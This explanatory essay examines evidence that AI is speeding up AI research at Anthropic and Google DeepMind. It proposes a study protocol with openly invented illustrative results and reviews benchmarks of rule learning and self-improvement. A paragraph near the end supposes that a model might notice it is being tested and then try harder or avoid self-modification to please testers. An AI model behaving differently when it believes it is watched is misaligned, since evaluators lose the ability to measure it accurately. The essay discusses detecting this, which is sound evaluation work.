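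Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that the company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and its expectations for future models rather than anything observed in current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already passed an early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

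By contrast, Google DeepMind had reported a month earlier that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing and organisational investment. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

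On 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI systems helped researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs in later models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the self-improvement process ran on its own.

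The October report and the November remarks can both be true. If each advance is harder than the last, a lab might need AI's help just to keep up its old pace, and AI would be a major factor in progress without speeding it up. Most of the Gemini 4 models also came out after Argon, so things may have changed. But an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and a quick series of releases could reflect a company's product schedule. The difference between Google and Anthropic may also be real, but each measured its own models with its own index, so the results are hard to compare directly.

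People at Google also use "recursive self-improvement" differently. In August 2026 DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, reserved the term for a model that independently redesigns its whole architecture and develops new models. 鲍 reports in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注* that Sekhon considered current technology far from this. He called the use of models to design parts of other models a precursor, and compared it to using steam engines to build the next generation of steam engines. By his definition, what Kavukcuoglu described in November was still a precursor.

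The steam engine comparison shows why this isn't yet self-modification by one system. A factory whose engines help to build better engines is improving, but no single engine is changing itself. If we count the whole factory as the system, including its engineers, then Anthropic or Google may well be modifying itself. But so is any company that uses its own products to make better ones, so we learn little about AI by defining the system this broadly.

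Human involvement alone doesn't settle whether a system counts as self-modifying, because people also chose the tests and the parents in *Hyperagents*. But the agents there wrote the changes themselves, whereas at Google people took part in most of the changes to the code. A laboratory would start to resemble a large hyperagent if models proposed the experiments, made the changes and decided what to train next, and people set only the budget and the tests.

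METR also couldn't use most of the controls that work for a small agent. It had no copy of Anthropic with last year's models, so it compared the company with its own past, when the staff, their ideas and the available computing were all different. A company could run part of the missing control by giving randomly chosen research teams an older model for a few months and keeping computing budgets equal across teams. The gap in progress between these teams and the rest would give a direct estimate of how much the newer model contributes, which METR had to infer from interviews and trends. If there were no gap, better AI would not be the cause of the speed-up.

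## How could one study separate all three levels?

A small experiment can include controls that METR lacked at Anthropic, because researchers can keep an unchanged copy of the system and choose each copy's inputs. Nobody has run the protocol below, and its results are invented for illustration. The first part tests whether a system that has learned one rule is reusing patterns or applying the rule. The second part presents a series of new rules and tests whether the system learns them faster after changing itself.

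### One invented rule and four kinds of question

The researchers write a program that generates small rule systems. In one system, coloured beads with one to nine rings fuse in pairs. The new bead takes the colour of the bead with fewer rings, and its number of rings is twice the larger number minus the smaller. A red bead with seven rings and a blue bead with four therefore make a blue bead with ten. Other systems use different rules for the colour and the number of rings.

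The researchers fine-tune a model on 200 solved examples without stating the rule, and keep a copy from before the training. They then ask four kinds of question:

- *Repeated.* A fusion from the training examples, in the same words.
- *Reworded.* The same fusion, described in a new sentence.
- *Changed rule.* The bead with fewer rings now plays the part of the bead with more, and vice versa. The beads above make a red bead with one ring, because 2 × 4 − 7 = 1. This makes the question a counterfactual task.
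- *Different domain.* Villages merge as the beads did, with patron saints in place of colours and wells in place of rings. St Anne's village with 12 wells and St Bede's with 15 make a village of St Anne with 18. The training examples contained no pair of numbers like this.

Recall is enough for the repeated and reworded questions, as it was for the retold problems in the Generalization Spectrum. The other two kinds need easy control questions, like those for base 9. Two possible controls are "Which bead now supplies the colour?" and "What is 2 × 15 − 12?"

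New wording can also make a problem needlessly harder. The forum post *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* criticises a well-known test that disguised block-stacking puzzles. The disguised version used phrases such as "pain object" as statements of fact, and had one object "feast" another. A model might fail because the sentences break English grammar, and a person would also struggle with the most heavily disguised versions.

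To keep the systems out of the training data, the researchers can generate them after the model's training ends and never put them online. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes a further check for tasks in invented languages, a search of large text collections that found none of the distinctive prompts, answers or word sequences. But a rule can be familiar even if the sentences are new. For example, doubling one number and subtracting another is ordinary school arithmetic. Testing the copy of the model from before it was trained on the 200 examples shows how well it does without them.

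### A series of new rules, then a freeze

Next, the researchers give the system 12 new rule systems in random order. For each one, they show it solved examples one at a time and regularly test it on new questions until it gets nine out of ten right. They record how many examples it needed.

Researchers run two copies of the AI with equal computing budgets. Both may take notes, write programs, edit their own instructions or retrain themselves on data they have written. One copy keeps these changes for the next system, while the researchers reset the other before each new system. If only the first copy gets faster, the later systems weren't simply easier.

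In the freezing test, after the twelfth system, the researchers block all further lasting changes and introduce a new domain from a different generator, such as rules for which trains may share a track. They compare how many examples the frozen copy and an unchanged copy need to learn it. If the frozen copy needs fewer, its earlier changes made it a better learner outside the family it practised on.

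If the advantage disappears, either the freeze or the new domain could be responsible. Two more tests separate these causes. In one, the frozen copy learns another system from the old family. In the other, a copy that is still allowed to change itself learns the new domain.

The freezing test has a precedent in *Hyperagents*, where Zhang and colleagues fixed the part of the system that makes improvements before testing it on a new job. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a stricter control for a program that repairs the failures of another learner. The program revises itself once with the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs and once without it. If the revision made with that knowledge handles new failures better than both the other revision and the original program, the earlier experience has improved the program's ability to improve itself. The freezing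 test alone can't show this, because it only measures how fast the system learns.

### What each level predicts

The table gives invented results for three idealised systems. The last one applies principles and also modifies itself. Percentages are the share of answers that were correct, and the other figures are the number of examples each system needed.

| Test | Pattern reuse | Principle transfer | Self-modification with principle transfer |
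|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Reworded questions | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| Changed rule | 4% | 88% | 88% |
| Different domain | 6% | 86% | 86% |
| First system in the series | 82 | 20 | 20 |
| Twelfth system, after a reset | 82 | 20 | 20 |
| Twelfth system, changes kept | 82 | 20 | 8 |
| Fresh domain, unchanged copy | 90 | 25 | 25 |
| Fresh domain, frozen copy | 90 | 25 | 12 |

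A system that reuses patterns can still learn each new rule system eventually. There are 36 pairs of different numbers from one to nine. If a system stores the result for each pair it sees and picks up the simple pattern in the colours, it can answer about $1-(35/36)^n$ of new questions after $n$ random examples, which reaches 90% at about 82. Passing the check doesn't prove that a system has the rule. Results on the changed rule are more informative, especially if most of the wrong answers fit the old rule.

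Self-modification makes no difference to the first four rows. Its effect appears only in the series, where the last system needs 8 examples instead of 20 if it keeps its changes. In the fresh domain it needs 12 instead of 25, about half as many.

Real results would probably be less tidy. Suppose a model gets 97% of repeated questions right but 60% of the village questions, which are in a different domain. If its rule gives the right answer 97% of the time and its stored patterns never do, it used the rule on about 62% of the village questions. Suppose it also needs 9 examples for the twelfth system when it keeps its changes, but 23 in the fresh domain, compared with 25 for the unchanged copy. Then it has become much better at learning rules about merging objects, but there is little sign that it has become better at learning in general.

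This part of the protocol can use training time transfer, which Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues define in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* as the time that earlier training on one task saves in learning another. They also define a version that counts the time spent on the earlier task. If the 12 practice systems took 160 examples in total and the frozen copy then saves 13 on each new domain, the practice saves more examples than it used only after 13 domains.

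### How many questions and runs are enough?

With few questions, chance can produce a large difference between two scores. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when none exists, and want an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a real difference of a given size. To separate 60% accuracy from 40%, the number of independent questions needed in each condition is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\times0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.6\times0.4+0.4\times0.6}\right)^2}{(0.6-0.4)^2}\approx 97$$

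Here 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and 0.5 is the average of the two accuracies. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports a similar calculation for a real experiment, which needed 92 attempts per condition to separate 59.5% from 78.6%.

Ninety-seven questions about the beads would not be enough, because they all depend on the same rule. A model that has misunderstood the rule will get most of them wrong together. If each system supplies $m$ questions and the results within a system have a correlation of $\rho$, the total must be larger by a factor of

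$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With ten questions per system and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The study then needs about 359 questions per condition, from 36 systems, and the researchers would have to repeat the first part of the protocol for each system. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect models' judgments, collected 8,387 observations on 63 items and calculated that they were equivalent to only about 870 independent ones.

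Giving two copies the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, because a hard question is usually hard for both. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, about 48 independent questions are enough to separate 60% from 40%. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) analysed 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard and found that pairing typically cut the number of questions needed by slightly more than half. Even so, 11 of the 40 displayed rankings fell short of the same standard of 5% significance and 80% power.

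The researchers need to repeat the whole series of 12 systems because the 12 results are not independent: a useful note written during the second system can speed up all the later ones. If the number of examples needed has a standard deviation of 10 between runs, detecting an average saving of 8 examples takes about 25 runs of each copy, which could be expensive with a leading model.

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback* reports a 27.6-point difference in one model's score, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 34.9 points, so it could neither establish an effect of that size nor rule it out. To claim that faster learning disappeared after the freeze, researchers would need enough runs to rule out any speedup they consider important.

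### Thresholds, people and harnesses

The researchers should publish their thresholds before they see any results. For principle transfer, they might require at least 75% accuracy in the different domain. For self-modification that improves learning in general, they might require the frozen copy to need at most two-thirds as many examples as the unchanged copy. These thresholds are arbitrary, but fixing them in advance prevents anyone from choosing thresholds that suit the results.

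People should take the same tests. Researchers can't reset a person's memory, but they can recruit new participants for the twelfth system and compare them with people who have already worked through the other eleven. Both groups need the same instructions and the same chance to take notes.

The choice of people to compare with AI agents also matters. In *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 21 to 30 college students played each of 20 text games with hidden rules. The best player's peak score in each game averaged 84.3, higher than the score of any AI agent tested. But this comparison favours the people, because the agents' scores were averages over repeated trials. The top five players averaged 75.1, below Claude Opus 5.5's 80.1.

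The same study shows why the protocol needs several harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol's peak score rose from 57.0 in OpenCode, a general-purpose harness, to 74.3 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The model's improvement between early and late attempts also rose, from 14.5 to 22.2 points. A study should use at least one harness shared by all models and one that each model's developer designed for it. If the conclusions differ between the two, each applies only to that combination of model and harness.

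A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and might then try harder than usual or avoid changing itself because it thinks the testers would disapprove. The researchers can present half the systems as ordinary work, such as checking a supplier's records, and half as puzzles. They can also search the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test and compare the runs with and without them. A difference would suggest, but not prove, that noticing the test affected the results, since stronger reasoners may both notice more tests and solve more problems. The instructions should state which changes the model may make, so that caution isn't mistaken for inability.

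### Published proposals

Several published tests contain parts of this protocol. *Numberwang*, a forum post, describes a pilot test, run in late 2024, of whether language models can do a minimal form of science. Each model saw three lists of numbers that obeyed a hidden rule, such as containing an odd number of odd numbers. It could then propose five new lists per round, for up to 19 rounds, and was told which ones obeyed the rule. Eleven models found an average of 11% of the ten rules. The best model found four, but only three on each of two reruns. Models often tried to confirm their guesses rather than refute them.

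Some of those rules had probably appeared in the models' training data, so the post proposes a larger test in randomly generated worlds. One world might contain "zorples", each with a numerical "zibblosity" that doubles when someone "splorficates" the zorple. The model has to discover this rule by choosing experiments. *zorple-science* (eggsyntax, 2024) provides code for building such worlds. The post also asks people on both sides of the debate to predict the results and say whether a surprising result would change their minds, which would be useful in any study of this kind.

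A benchmark from ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, also gives an AI scientist called Albert up to 24 hours to look for hidden rules in five virtual worlds, including ones based on chemistry, ecology and genetics. ARIA notes that this tests scientific search under controlled conditions, not discovery in a real laboratory. Both proposals let the system choose its own experiments, whereas the bead protocol supplies the examples. But finding one rule, even a difficult one, doesn't show whether the system will find the next one faster.

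Learn2Play Bench comes closer, because its agents play each game repeatedly. The rules are deliberately odd: in one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work doesn't. With Kimi K3 as the model, agents improved by 16.9 points between early and late attempts when they kept full records, and by 0.3 when they kept nothing. Comparing these two conditions is much like comparing a copy that keeps its changes with one that researchers reset.

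Li and colleagues also compared unchanged games with versions that changed the characters or layout but kept the rule. The table shows the average improvement per attempt, in points.

| Model in OpenCode | Same game each time | Changed surroundings, same rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |

In one game, Opus 5 applied what it had learned about earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences again. This is evidence that Opus 5 relied more on the underlying rule. However, the benchmark measures improvement within each game, so it doesn't test whether playing 19 games makes an agent faster at learning the twentieth.

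Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, focus on the efficiency of self-improvement. Their agents played chess, Go, Hex and the dungeon game NetHack. The model's weights stayed fixed, but each agent could revise a store of notes, strategies and programs that later copies inherited. In the board games, the researchers tested every version on games that the agent could not learn from. They define plasticity as the gain in score divided by the cost of learning:

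$$P=\frac{S_T-S_0}{C_T}$$

Here $S_0$ and $S_T$ are the scores at the start and after $T$ rounds, and $C_T$ is the total cost of practice and revision. The main results measure the gain only up to the point where improvement levels off. Across the three board games, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 percentage points per $1,000 and Claude Fable 5 gained 57, although Fable 5 reached the higher final score. In NetHack, however, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell from about 570 to 420.

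Gains against stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent, so the notes transferred only partly. All four games are also old and well documented, so an agent may have written down strategies it already knew from pretraining. Adding a series of unfamiliar games and a freeze would bring this design close to the second part of the bead protocol.

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses realistic office and technical work instead of games. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, and later levels build on earlier ones. In one task, an agent compares two versions of a processor design, then uses its findings to diagnose a fault, repair it and write a notice for customers. The best system completed 47.7% of all levels. Failing one level also counts as failing all later levels, so a low score could reflect either poor learning or difficult work. Allowing a second submission with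 feedback raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but a second attempt might help even without learning.

### Results that would remain ambiguous

A leading model might need only three examples for every system, whether or not it keeps its changes. It would then have little room to improve, and the study couldn't show whether it was able to modify itself usefully. More complicated rules would help, but they would also make failures harder to interpret. Li and colleagues describe an agent that correctly stated the rules for assigning hotel guests to safe rooms but didn't plan ahead when using up the rooms, which left a later guest with nowhere safe to stay.

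Faster learning in the series could come from a saved list of the rules used so far. By the twelfth system, the copy might try each old rule until one fits. This is self-modification, but it relies on reusing patterns. The researchers could delete the list from the copy's notes and repeat the test. This would be harder if the copy had retrained its weights, because they wouldn't know which weight changes stored the list.

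If the copy fails in the fresh domain, it may have written no useful notes, not consulted its notes, or consulted them and still gone wrong. Singh and colleagues sorted failures into these three groups using file records and another model's judgments. Ignoring relevant notes was common among the agents that improved least. When an agent used a note and still failed, the researchers could not tell from the records whether the note was bad or the agent had applied it badly.

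Perfect scores leave some doubt as well. A model that answers all 97 independent questions correctly could still have an error rate of about 3%. Its errors might also all fall in a range of inputs nobody tested, as in the "quus" puzzle that Barman and colleagues apply to language models.
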